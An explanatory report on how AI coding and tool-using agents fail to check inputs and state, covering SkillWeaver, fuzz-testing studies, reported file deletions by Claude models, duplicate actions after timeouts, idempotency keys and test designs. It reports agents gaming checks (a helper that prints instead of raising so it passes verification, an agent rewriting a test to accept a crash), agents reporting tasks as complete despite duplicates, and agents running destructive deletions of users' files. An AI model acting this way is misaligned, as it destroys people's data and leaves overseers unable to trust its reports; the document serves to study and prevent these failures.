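Some agents write helpers for their own later use. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi et al., 2025), an agent based on GPT-4o explored websites and saved what it learned as Python functions that click buttons and fill in forms. These functions raised the agent's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, from 22.6% to 29.8%, and that of the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 9.2% to 14.1%.

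The system tested each new function by running it. It counted a function as verified if the run raised no exception, Python's signal that something has gone wrong. One function, `update_product_quantity`, was supposed to change the number of items in stock on a shop's administration page. It worked for two products, then timed out on a third because it couldn't find a button.

The model could have found out why the button was missing. Instead it put a condition around every step. In simplified form, the last step became:

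```python
if button_exists("Save"):
    click("Save")
else:
    print("No Save button")
```

If the button is missing, the function now prints a line and ends normally. The stock hasn't changed, but the function passes the test because no exception occurs. The model's instructions were to recover from errors or raise them again, not just print them.

The condition itself is a sensible precondition check, and only the response to it is wrong. With two changes, the helper would fail cleanly:

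```python
if not button_exists("Save"):
    raise RuntimeError("No Save button; stock is unchanged")
click("Save")
if read_quantity() != new_quantity:
    raise RuntimeError("The page does not show the new quantity")
```

The final test checks the postcondition, so it also catches a Save button that exists but doesn't work. A printed message is much weaker than an exception. An agent that calls the helper directly may read the message, but another function that calls the helper continues to its next step. Some functions in SkillWeaver call several others.

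Other helpers leave the caller to check a precondition that is stated only in their description. `express_checkout` opens the shopping cart and clicks through to "Place Order". According to its description, the caller must make sure that the cart contains the desired items. The function fails harmlessly with a timeout if the cart is empty, but it buys whatever is in the cart, even if the items are wrong.

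Zheng and colleagues found that malfunctioning helpers were only "occasionally" marked as verified, and they don't give a rate. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. But the weakness is in the test, which a newer model could also pass by writing a function that does nothing, since such a function never raises an exception.

### Agent-written programs under random input

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found that agent-written versions of ten standard Linux programs, including `grep`, `make` and `less`, handled bad input better than the versions written by people. They had Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, write the new versions in C from the user manuals, without access to the originals. Then they ran both sets of programs on random input, a method called fuzz testing.

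The researchers used two kinds of input. For the older method, they generated 4,280 random files, ranging from under a kilobyte to 100 megabytes and totaling about 12 gigabytes. Some contained arbitrary bytes and others only printable characters, with or without line breaks. The researchers also chose the command-line options at random, including each with a probability of one half.

The newer method used a tool called AFL++, which started from a few valid and malformed examples and altered them repeatedly. It kept the alterations that made the program run code it had not run before. AFL++ varied the data in one series of tests and the command-line arguments in another. It could not test `less`, which needs an interactive terminal.

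Shafique and colleagues defined a failure as a program crashing or hanging. They traced each failure to its cause and counted each cause once per program version.

| | Standard versions | Agent-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Distinct hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Programs with at least one failure | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

These are counts of separate bugs, not the share of inputs that caused a failure. Both crashes and one of the hangs in the agent-written programs came from existing libraries that the standard versions also use. Another hang came from a slow algorithm the agent chose for `ptx`, an indexing program. The program took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

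Several of the bugs in the standard versions come from missing input checks of the kind discussed above. In `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, a user can refer to an argument by its number. The program checks that the number isn't too high but doesn't check whether it is negative. A number such as 22222222222 is too large for the variable that stores it and becomes negative, so it passes the check and crashes the program. The standard `make` crashes when a definition refers to itself indirectly, whereas the agent-written version limits the depth of such references and reports an error.

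So agents can write code that handles bad input very well, though these agents worked under unusually favourable conditions. Their instructions were to program defensively and validate input from outside. Separate agents then audited each program up to 20 times for unchecked inputs and other faults, and people supervised the work. `make` went through 14 rounds of security audit.

Shafique and colleagues cite two less encouraging results for agents that work without such a process. In a 2022 test by Pearce and colleagues, about 40% of the programs completed by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, had vulnerabilities. In a 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the best agent added features to existing code correctly and securely in only 23.8% of cases.

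Fuzz testing, like the test in SkillWeaver, can miss inputs that a program accepts but ignores, because ignoring an input doesn't cause a crash. During development, the agent-written `less` accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect. They remained after four audits, and the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some of the tests the agents had written checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

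The agent-written `make` passed all of the agents' own tests and more than 20 rounds of audit against the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

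## Changing files and records without reading their current state

A call can have well-formed arguments from a reliable source and still do damage if the files or records are not as the agent assumes. Suppose a colleague at the accounting firm moved the bakery's signed contracts into the `drafts` folder this morning. When asked to delete old drafts, the agent makes the same call that would have been correct yesterday, but it now deletes the contracts. Only a state check on the folder would reveal the problem.

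In August and September 2026, three developers reported that Claude models had deleted their files after making a wrong assumption of this kind. The press reports are based on the developers' own accounts, including two Reddit posts, so they are better evidence of how such a mistake can happen than of the details of these cases.

### A home folder taken for a stray backup

One developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, published on 7 August 2026, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove the stray copy with this command:

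```
rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"
```

`rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, where `/c/Users/harih` is another way of writing `C:\Users\harih`, the developer's own profile folder. The agent expected the Windows spelling and took the other one for the backup. It then replied, "Sorry, typo." (The developer wrote that the agent had wiped the entire drive, but the command covers only the profile folder.)

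The model wrongly assumed that two different paths led to two different folders. Converting both paths to the same form would have shown that they led to the same folder. Listing the folder's contents would also have helped, since a fresh backup shouldn't contain files that the developer had saved a minute earlier.

The conversion has to follow the rules of the shell that will run the deletion. A Windows program working on drive C would read `/c/Users/harih` as `C:\c\Users\harih`, a different folder. A check in that program could approve the path, and the shell would then delete the real profile. This difference may also explain how a backup ended up in the wrong place, but that is a guess.

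### A safety test that deleted 700 GB

Sebastien Guillemot's agents kept leaving temporary files in the `/tmp` folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, published on 28 August 2026, describes how he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own folder in `/tmp` and delete it afterwards. Fable suggested code to detect agents that were still running, which Guillemot found too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to review the script. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, which deleted Guillemot's 700 GB home directory, including a week's work, while testing the safeguards.

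The headline blames a "fatal variable collision", which means that two parts of a program used the same name for different values. This invented shell script has such a fault:

```bash
is_safe() {
    target="$HOME"            # the folder to protect
    [ "$1" != "$target" ]
}

target="/tmp/agent-7"
is_safe "$target" && delete "$target"
```

The function `is_safe` receives `/tmp/agent-7`, compares it with the home folder and correctly reports that they differ. But in this kind of shell, setting a variable inside a function also changes it outside the function. The check therefore leaves `target` set to the home folder, and `delete` then runs on that folder.

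The script doesn't confirm that the value it checked is still the value it will delete. Declaring the variable inside the function as `local` would fix this example. Putting the check inside the deletion function would give more general protection, because it would test the path about to be deleted and refuse anything outside `/tmp`. A test of deletion safeguards should also run on a throwaway folder, where a failed safeguard does no damage. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, but one run can't show what Fable would have done.

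### 48,218 files behind a link

In September, a developer had Claude Code repair software for analysing old stock-options data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (25 September 2026) reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, citing a Reddit post that its author has since removed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises TechRadar's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent wrote the clean-up script itself.

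The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows folder entries that point to other folders. The script treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also damaged the local Git repository, which held the project's history, and the developer had no remote copy.

The script treated everything that appeared to be inside the test folder as if it were stored there. Resolving the test folder's path, as in the earlier example with the bakery's files, would not have caught this, because that folder was in the right place and the junctions were inside it. The script needed to check whether each entry was a junction before opening it, and to remove any junction without touching the folder it pointed to. Even a programmer who thinks of links can easily get this wrong. In Python, the usual test for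 a link, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and a separate test has existed only since version 3.12.

All three deletions ran without an error because each path existed. When an agent assumes that a file exists and it doesn't, the call normally returns an error and changes nothing. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents realistic computer tasks, missing files or paths accounted for 59.5% of the failed calls to file tools. That figure covers only failed calls, so it would not include a successful deletion of the wrong folder.

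### How often coding agents destroy files

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for such failures in 16,586 GitHub issues that users posted about 13 coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these down to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures, each of which could have several labels.

In 134 incidents (24.5%), the agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without permission. Only violations of the user's instructions were more common, at 221. Users reported data loss in 170 incidents.

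An agent may delete a file it has read and understood, so not every destructive operation comes from a missing state check. Of the causes Al Hasan and Biswas assigned, the closest to a missing check is "contextual retrieval failure", where the agent loses track of the project's current state or works from old information. They assigned it to 105 incidents. In one, the agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the live code, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a feature that already existed.

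The same mistake can also lead an agent to create resources that aren't needed. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data or which services already existed, so it created duplicate services and a database that cost $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

We can't tell from these numbers how often agents make such mistakes, because the study has no count of the runs that went well. More than 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, but developers may use agents most for those tasks. Users are also more likely to report a lost project than an overwritten paragraph, which they may never notice. Many of the reports concern a few popular tools such as Claude Code, and none is later than January 2026, before the three deletions above.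 The study does establish that destructive operations are a recurring kind of serious failure in ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that harnesses require an agent to read a project's current state before any high-impact edit and to confirm changes to critical files. This would help with the stale notes and the duplicate cloud services, but it doesn't always help when the agent's own earlier call may have changed the state.

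### When the agent does not know whether its call ran

Suppose the shop's agent calls `refund` and gets no response. Retrying may pay the customer twice, but if the first request never arrived and the agent doesn't retry, the customer gets no refund.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents using nine models across 25,930 runs, on tasks such as billing customers, sending email and starting software deployments. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Li made chosen calls to six simulated services go wrong in different ways and used a ledger to record what each service had really done.

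The table shows how often the action happened more than once, for six frontier models and two weaker ones.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the confirmation got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still on its way and ran 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
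| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the best models look for the charge or email before sending the request again. This almost always prevents a duplicate when the first request has already run. But if the first request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the agent sends a second request, and both run. The duplicate rate in this situation ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

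Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, summarise Li as finding that frontier agents repeated a write (a call that changes something) in 56–74% of episodes. The upper figure comes from runs in which the agent sent one request, the network duplicated it, and the agent saw a normal success message. It therefore doesn't really measure the agents' behaviour, which is why all six frontier models scored 74% or 75%. Li deliberately caused the fault in both sets of runs, so the figures don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

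### Why looking again is not enough

Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose the delayed request runs δ seconds after the timeout, and a completed refund takes another λ seconds to appear in the shop's records. Until δ + λ seconds have passed, the agent reads the same records as it would if the request had been lost.

If the request really is lost, the agent has to send it again to finish the task. Call the time by which it always finishes T. In the delayed case it sees the same records, so it also sends the refund again by time T. Whenever

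δ > T + λ

the original request runs as well, and the customer gets two refunds.

Waiting is reliable only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, Δ. If the records lag by up to λ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds and then trust what it reads. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds plus the documented lag got 99% of the runs right. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

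Being able to check the result of a write can make models more likely to duplicate it. Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of unprotected writes when they could look up the result, but 13% when they couldn't. When they could look it up, they relied on a record that was not yet up to date. Otherwise, they usually asked a simulated human operator who knew what had happened.

Li found a similar effect when GPT-6 Sol was told that a protective layer would check before any retry. Among runs with a delayed request, the share in which the model asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Automatic retries by the software under the model also cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%, because the software had already resent the request before the model learned of a problem.

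Users would rarely hear about these problems from the agent. It reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, including runs where the network had duplicated the request and the agent had no sign of it.

### Idempotency keys

A call is idempotent if running it twice leaves the same state as running it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying $40 isn't. An idempotency key makes a payment safe to repeat. The caller attaches an identifier for this particular refund:

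```json
{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40, "key": "refund-request-318"}
```

The tool stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the tool returns the stored result without paying again. It has to record the key and the payment in one indivisible step, because otherwise it could check the key for two simultaneous requests before recording it for either, and pay twice.

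Li compared the original services, most of which did not accept keys, with versions that accepted one for every write that wasn't already idempotent. The models attached keys in 98% of the runs without any extra protection, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Models repeated a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from two retries with a changed key, such as one ending in `-retry1`.

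The key therefore has to stay the same for every attempt at one action and differ between actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

k = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

where the hash turns its inputs into a short code and the time bucket is the current time, rounded. With ten-minute buckets, a request at 10:09 and its retry at 10:11 get different keys, so the tool pays twice. Two intentional, identical purchases at 10:02 and 10:05 get the same key, so the second never happens. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen arguments and remembers it for 24 hours by default, which carries the same risk of suppressing a second action that the user wanted. It is safer for the harness to create one key when the agent first decides on an action and to reuse it for every retry.

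An idempotency key doesn't prevent a wrong action. If the agent refunds the toaster by mistake, the key only ensures that the shop refunds it exactly once. The tool still needs to check whether the toaster has already been refunded, because a refund made by an employee would not carry the agent's key.

### What keys do not solve

Even if nobody pays twice, the agent may not know whether anybody paid at all. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separated these two problems by switching off parts of a harness one at a time. The full version works roughly as follows:

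1. It writes the planned action into its own ledger.
2. It sends the call with a key.
3. It marks the action as completed once it has a record of the result.
4. After a crash, it asks the service whether any unfinished action took effect. Xu calls this reconciliation.

Xu stopped the program after the service had acted but before step 3. With every component enabled, the harness recovered the correct outcome in all 100 known cases. Without reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 cases, so the shop's agent could not tell the customer that the shop had paid.

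This appears to conflict with Li, who proves that repeating a request with the same key until an answer arrives is enough. But Li assumes that a repeated request returns the original result, so retrying also reveals the outcome of the first attempt, whereas Xu's harness without reconciliation marks an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't ask the service again.

The experiment also shows that a state check inside the tool can stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. In a further test, Xu dropped or delayed the service's response and had simpler harnesses resend each request. Every repeated alert and ticket update took effect a second time. Repeated changes to a case's state never did, because the service accepted a change only if the case was still in the expected earlier state, and the first request had already changed it.

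The full harness, with these protections, handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as completed without stored evidence, so when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. All the tests used one small harness, a service that Xu had built, and 96 model replies recorded in advance. They show clearly what each mechanism does in that setup, but the slowdown and the share of unresolved actions could be quite different elsewhere.

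### Eight ways for successful calls to go wrong

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes duplicates as one of eight problems. In the paper's opening example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls work, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't return.

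| Problem | Example | What the tools would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice again after a timeout | A way to recognise the repeat |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that a payment went through, but it never ran | A reliable answer about the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that never ran | The same answer, before the refund |
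| Uncompensated residue | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket | A way to undo the booking, or to hold it first |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out, and then the manager refuses approval | A preview or a provisional version |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that the agent has since given up | A record of what depends on the booking |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish different edits of the same old file | An agreed order, or a check for newer versions |
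| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

The top three come from the three things an agent can do when it doesn't know whether a call ran: repeat it, continue as if it had run, or try to undo it. Databases have recovery procedures that eventually settle whether an operation took effect. Outside web services usually aren't included in these procedures, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service provides a way to check.

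Of the listed problems, conflicting edits are the closest to a missing state check on a file. Each agent may have read the file carefully, but one then overwrites the other's changes. A tool can prevent this by requiring every edit to include the version it started from and refusing the edit if the file has changed since. Trofimov and Novikov derived their list by reasoning about possible sequences of events, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. It also leaves out plain mistakes such as booking the wrong city.

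### What tools declare about themselves

An agent could choose its checks better if it knew what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four optional hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether it is idempotent (safe to call again with the same input), and whether it interacts with the outside world. Nothing enforces these hints. They also have no place for an idempotency key, a way to look up an outcome or a way to undo the action, which an agent needs after a timeout.

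Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry in July 2026 to see how developers use the hints. A single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 53% had at least one hint and 30% had all four. Across all the tools, 74% had at least one.

Only 3.1% of the tools were labeled as able to destroy something. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools, so the true share is unknown. They also left out servers that run only on the user's own computer, where many tools for editing local files would be. About half of the remote servers they tried gave no usable response.

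Even a correct warning may not change much. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that a harness often doesn't pass the hints on to the model, and they know of no small open model trained to act on them. Li added an explicit warning to the description of every write that wasn't safe to repeat, and the duplicate rate was 24% with the warnings and 22% without them.

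## Testing whether an agent checks its inputs

When every input is good, an agent that checks its inputs usually gets the same result as one that doesn't. A tester therefore has to supply a bad input and see what the agent does with it. There are three main ways to do this.

| Test | What the tester changes | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a detail | The user's request | Whether the agent asks for a missing value, looks it up or invents it | Whether it checks the values it does receive |
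| Corrupt a tool result | What a tool returns, while the real records stay correct | Whether the agent notices a wrong result before using it | Whether it compares its arguments with what a tool requires |
| Break a precondition | Data that the agent has to pass to a helper function | Whether the agent compares the data with the helper's stated requirement | Whether it would notice a requirement that nobody wrote down |

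Xiong and colleagues removed details from requests, and Gurram's swapped arguments come closest to a corrupted tool result.

### Three outcomes for one wrong price

Suppose `find_order` wrongly returns a price of $400 for the customer's $40 kettle. An agent that checks might look up her payment, find $40 and refund that amount. An agent that doesn't check passes 400 to `refund`. If `refund` compares the amount with what she paid, it rejects the call, which is a clean failure. Without that comparison, the shop loses $360, which is a silent failure.

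The agent behaved the same way in both failures, so a tester needs to look at both the agent's calls and the shop's records. A tester who looked only at the records would find no wrong payment after the clean failure, and might credit the agent with a check that the tool made. The lost $360 would not show up in the agent's calls.

### Visible errors and bad data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a program that runs an agent with working tools and saves every result. The program then repeats the task with the saved results, but replaces one of them with a fault. It tests 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios each, and uses fixed rules to decide whether the agent passes. The table shows the average number of passes across five agent configurations for the eight types that don't involve an attacker.

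| What the tool returned | What the agent had to do to pass | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing within the time limit | Acknowledge it and not make up a result | 8.6 |
| A server error | Report it and not invent a value | 9.4 |
| A refusal of permission | Report it and not try a workaround | 8.8 |
| A renamed or missing field | Detect the mismatch | 10.0 |
| An out-of-date value | Warn that it may be out of date | 5.0 |
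| A value that conflicts with another tool's | Mention the conflict and not just pick one | 5.2 |
| An answer to a different question | Notice that it doesn't fit | 4.6 |
| An empty result without an error | Treat it as missing data, not as a "no" | 4.2 |

In the four security tests, which hide instructions or false claims in a tool's results or description, the averages ranged from 7.8 to 10.

For most of the passes in the upper half of the table, the tool had already reported a problem and the agent only had to be honest about it, so these passes aren't evidence of checking. In the lower half, only the content of the result was wrong. For example, one task asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with its year. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current.

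Four of the five configurations used older models: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The newest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 29 of the 40 bad-data tests, and Llama passed 13. Current frontier models might do better still. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Llama passed 77 of the 120 scenarios in the main comparison but 72 in a later run with nothing changed. The rules also match particular patterns, so an agent that adds a vague warning to every answer might pass some tests without checking anything.

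The program can also test a proposed fix against the same fault. When the harness automatically retried failed calls, Llama's passes for timeouts and refused permission rose from 3 to 10 in each case. Its passes for out-of-date values went from 4 to 3, since no error triggered a retry. The gain for refused permission is probably an artefact of the test, because the fault affected only one call and so the retry went through. A real service would normally refuse again.

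### Did the agent ever see the evidence?

An airline's agent calls a tool to change a passenger's flight. The tool returns "success", but the tester has blocked the change. In one run, the agent tells the passenger that she has a new flight. In another, it first opens the reservation, which still shows the old flight, and then tells her the same thing. The fault and the outcome are the same in both runs, but only in the second had the agent seen evidence that something was wrong.

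*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. The researchers put four kinds of fault into simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and recorded 1,191 faulty runs with five models. An agent took a faulty test only if it had first solved the same task without the fault. For each run, the researchers recorded when evidence against the false result reached the agent and when the agent first used the affected fact.

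In the main set of 141 runs with a blocked flight change, the agents accepted the false "success" in 101, or 72%. He and colleagues' counts can be divided by when the evidence arrived:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Accepted the false result |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the result | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The 72% figure combines two kinds of failure. In 84 of the 141 runs, the agent did not look for the evidence or looked too late. In another 17, it had the evidence in time but ignored it. A test should therefore report both how often the agent obtained the evidence before acting (57 of 141 runs, or 40%) and how often it then went ahead anyway (17 of those 57, or 30%).

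The models differed greatly in how often they read the reservation in time. GPT-5.6-Luna did so in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false result once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it in 30 runs, so those runs can't show whether it would have believed the evidence. Whether agents read the reservation also depended on the set-up. In a separate comparison with four of the models, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back. With the cue, agents saw the evidence in time in 54 of 115 runs and accepted the false result in 76. Without it, they never saw the evidence in time and accepted the false result in all 115 runs.

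An agent may fail to use evidence it has in view. In another test, the tool gave a false date for a return flight, which conflicted with the outbound flight in the same result. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

### How the design changes the score

A tester must also decide how often to corrupt the results. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents small tables to analyse and altered a tool's output but not the tables. For example, the tool reported the highest revenue, $450,000, for the wrong store.

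Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% of 118 such tasks in a single attempt. It solved 90% when told to check its first answer in a second attempt, but 100% when it made a fresh second attempt without that instruction. (On a sample of 20 tasks, human raters scored the two methods equally.) Tao and Yin corrupted only one result per task, so the second attempt could get clean data without any checking. In a smaller experiment, they controlled what data the second attempt received. Fresh attempts were right in all 48 cases with clean data and in none when all the relevant values were corrupted again, and reviews of the first attempt had almost the same results. In a test that corrupts only one result, an agent can therefore appear to check its inputs when it has only repeated the task.

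The result also depends on how plausible the wrong value is. The 68% that Yang and colleagues measured for web search applies only to plausible false answers, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The models repeated made-up names or implausible numbers in 37% of cases, and unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, in 13%. A score on such a test is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports how obvious the fault was.

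Using another model to score the runs adds errors. He and colleagues tried several automatic methods of deciding whether an agent had relied on the false result. One of the better methods used a model that also received a description of the fault. It wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 20 faulty runs it judged where the agent had not relied on the false result, apparently because it detected the fault and attributed it to the agent.

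A model judge may not receive the agent's tool calls. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a program that prepared transcripts for model judges and left out every tool call. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank. GPT-5.6-Luna still marked as errors 20 of the 26 blank steps where the agent had made an error and 22 of the 27 where it had not.

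In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 250 faulty runs alongside clean runs of the same tasks with the same inputs. The best model named the type of fault in only 24.8% of cases when given just the faulty run's record. Adding the clean run's record made some faults, such as oversized results, easier to identify, but not others.

### Published tests of coding agents

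Helper functions often have preconditions that the computer doesn't enforce. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly measurements that had no column names. The Python function `read_csv` used the first row of data in each file as column names. The program then combined the files into a table with 260 times as many rows as it should have had, without raising an error. A monitor detected the sudden growth.

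No published test seems to isolate whether coding agents check a helper's stated precondition without being told to. In the closest one, *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) corrupted input files in ten biological data analyses. The agent flagged the problem in seven. In one of these it stopped, as it should. In three it carried on by other means, such as running a different analysis or downloading reference data, and in another it continued until a later tool failed. In the remaining three tasks, it flagged nothing and analysed the bad data as if they were valid. In one of those, the sample information was scrambled and contradicted the instructions, and the agent produced wrong results.

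Fa and colleagues ran each corrupted task only once. Some of the files were unreadable, so even an agent that checked nothing would have had to stop. None of the tests involved a helper with a written requirement, so they can't show whether the agent read such a requirement and ignored it.

Other studies measure something slightly different:

- *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tells agents to write validation code from a specification. It measures whether they can write checks when asked, not whether they do so unprompted.
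- *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compares model-written code with human-written code for the same tasks. The model's code was less robust in 43.1% of cases, often because it lacked a check for missing values. Newer models may do better, and a missing check does no harm if the value is never missing.
- *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system that tests each program a model writes with empty results and missing fields. The program must report an error instead of giving an answer. The purpose is to validate the program before a live run, not to measure the model's habits.
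- *Safe by Accident* (2026) crashes model-written programs just before each change to the stored data, runs them again and examines what is left. The test judges the final state, but it supplies a crash and not a bad input.

### A test with a helper function

The missing test could use a small repository for the online shop, with this helper:

```python
def mean_score(scores):
    """Return the mean score. The list must not be empty."""
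    return sum(scores) / max(len(scores), 1)
```

The function returns 0 for an empty list without raising an error. The test depends on this because an exception would alert the agent, and the test would then measure how the agent reacts to errors.

Customers score products from 1 to 5. The clean input file contains these records, among several hundred others:

```json
{"kettle": [4, 5, 3], "toaster": [2, 3], "lamp": [4]}
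```

The corrupted file is identical except that the lamp's list is empty. The agent must write a program that uses `mean_score` to find all products with a mean below 3 and lists them in `withdraw.json`. The agent may not change `mean_score`, because other programs use it. Of the three products, only the toaster, with a mean of 2.5, should be in `withdraw.json`. Without a check for empty lists, the lamp gets a mean of 0 and the shop stops selling it, even though nobody has rated it.

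The agent does the task once with each file, starting from a fresh copy of the repository. Afterwards, hidden tests read `withdraw.json`. The harness also runs the agent's program again with a version of `mean_score` that records every list it receives.

| What the agent left | Did the helper receive an empty list? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The correct list, or no list and a message about the lamp | No | The agent checked |
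| No list, and an error | Yes | Clean failure |
| A wrong list and no error | Usually | Silent failure |

The agent's program can fail cleanly even though the helper raises no error. For instance, it may reject a mean of 0 because scores start at 1.

The recording helper also reveals when an agent gets the right result by luck. An agent might ignore `mean_score` and compute the mean with the data library pandas, which returns "not a number" for an empty list. Python treats "not a number is below 3" as false, so the lamp stays off the list even though the agent checked nothing. The recording helper receives no lists in such runs, which the tester should count separately.

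The tests have to be hidden because agents' own tests are weak evidence. Cuadron and Gupta found in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) that agents declare a request finished once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake. When asked whether finished code was correct, models were right only 53% of the time. An agent may also weaken a test it can see. In one case from *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), a test required a clear error message when inputs were missing, but the program crashed later while subtracting two missing values. The agent rewrote the test to accept that crash.

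The rest of the repository must be the same in both runs, because agents copy the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version, for example because it checked the length of the data. Agents produced secure solutions less often in the less secure version, by 35 percentage points on average. If other programs in the shop's repository check for empty lists before they call `mean_score`, the test partly measures imitation.

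When Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents found the flaw in 70% of cases. So an agent may recognise a problem when asked but not look for it while working. To find out whether an agent is able to check its inputs, a tester can add a third run that uses the corrupted file and tells the agent to check the helper's requirements. An agent that succeeds only with this instruction can check but doesn't do so by default.

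The program from the clean run is also worth testing on the corrupted file. The agent wrote that program without seeing an empty record, so if it handles the lamp correctly, the agent added the check because of the helper's description or out of general caution.

### Results for 200 pairs

Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs and gets these invented results. A run counts as wrong if it leaves an incorrect list and raises no error.

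| | Corrupted run not wrong | Corrupted run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean run not wrong** | 162 | 22 |
| **Clean run wrong** | 6 | 10 |

The agent was wrong in 6 + 10 = 16 of the clean runs (8%) and 22 + 10 = 32 of the corrupted runs (16%), so the empty record raised the error rate by 8 percentage points. Using the corrupted runs alone would have overstated the effect as 16 points, because it would have included the 8% error rate the agent has with good data.

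The same difference follows from the 28 pairs in which only one run was wrong:

(22 − 6) / 200 = 0.08

The other 172 pairs had the same outcome in both runs, so they don't favour either side. If the empty record had no effect, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact test, known as McNemar's, asks how often 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 6:

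p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,6)] / 2²⁸ = 2 × 499,178 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.004

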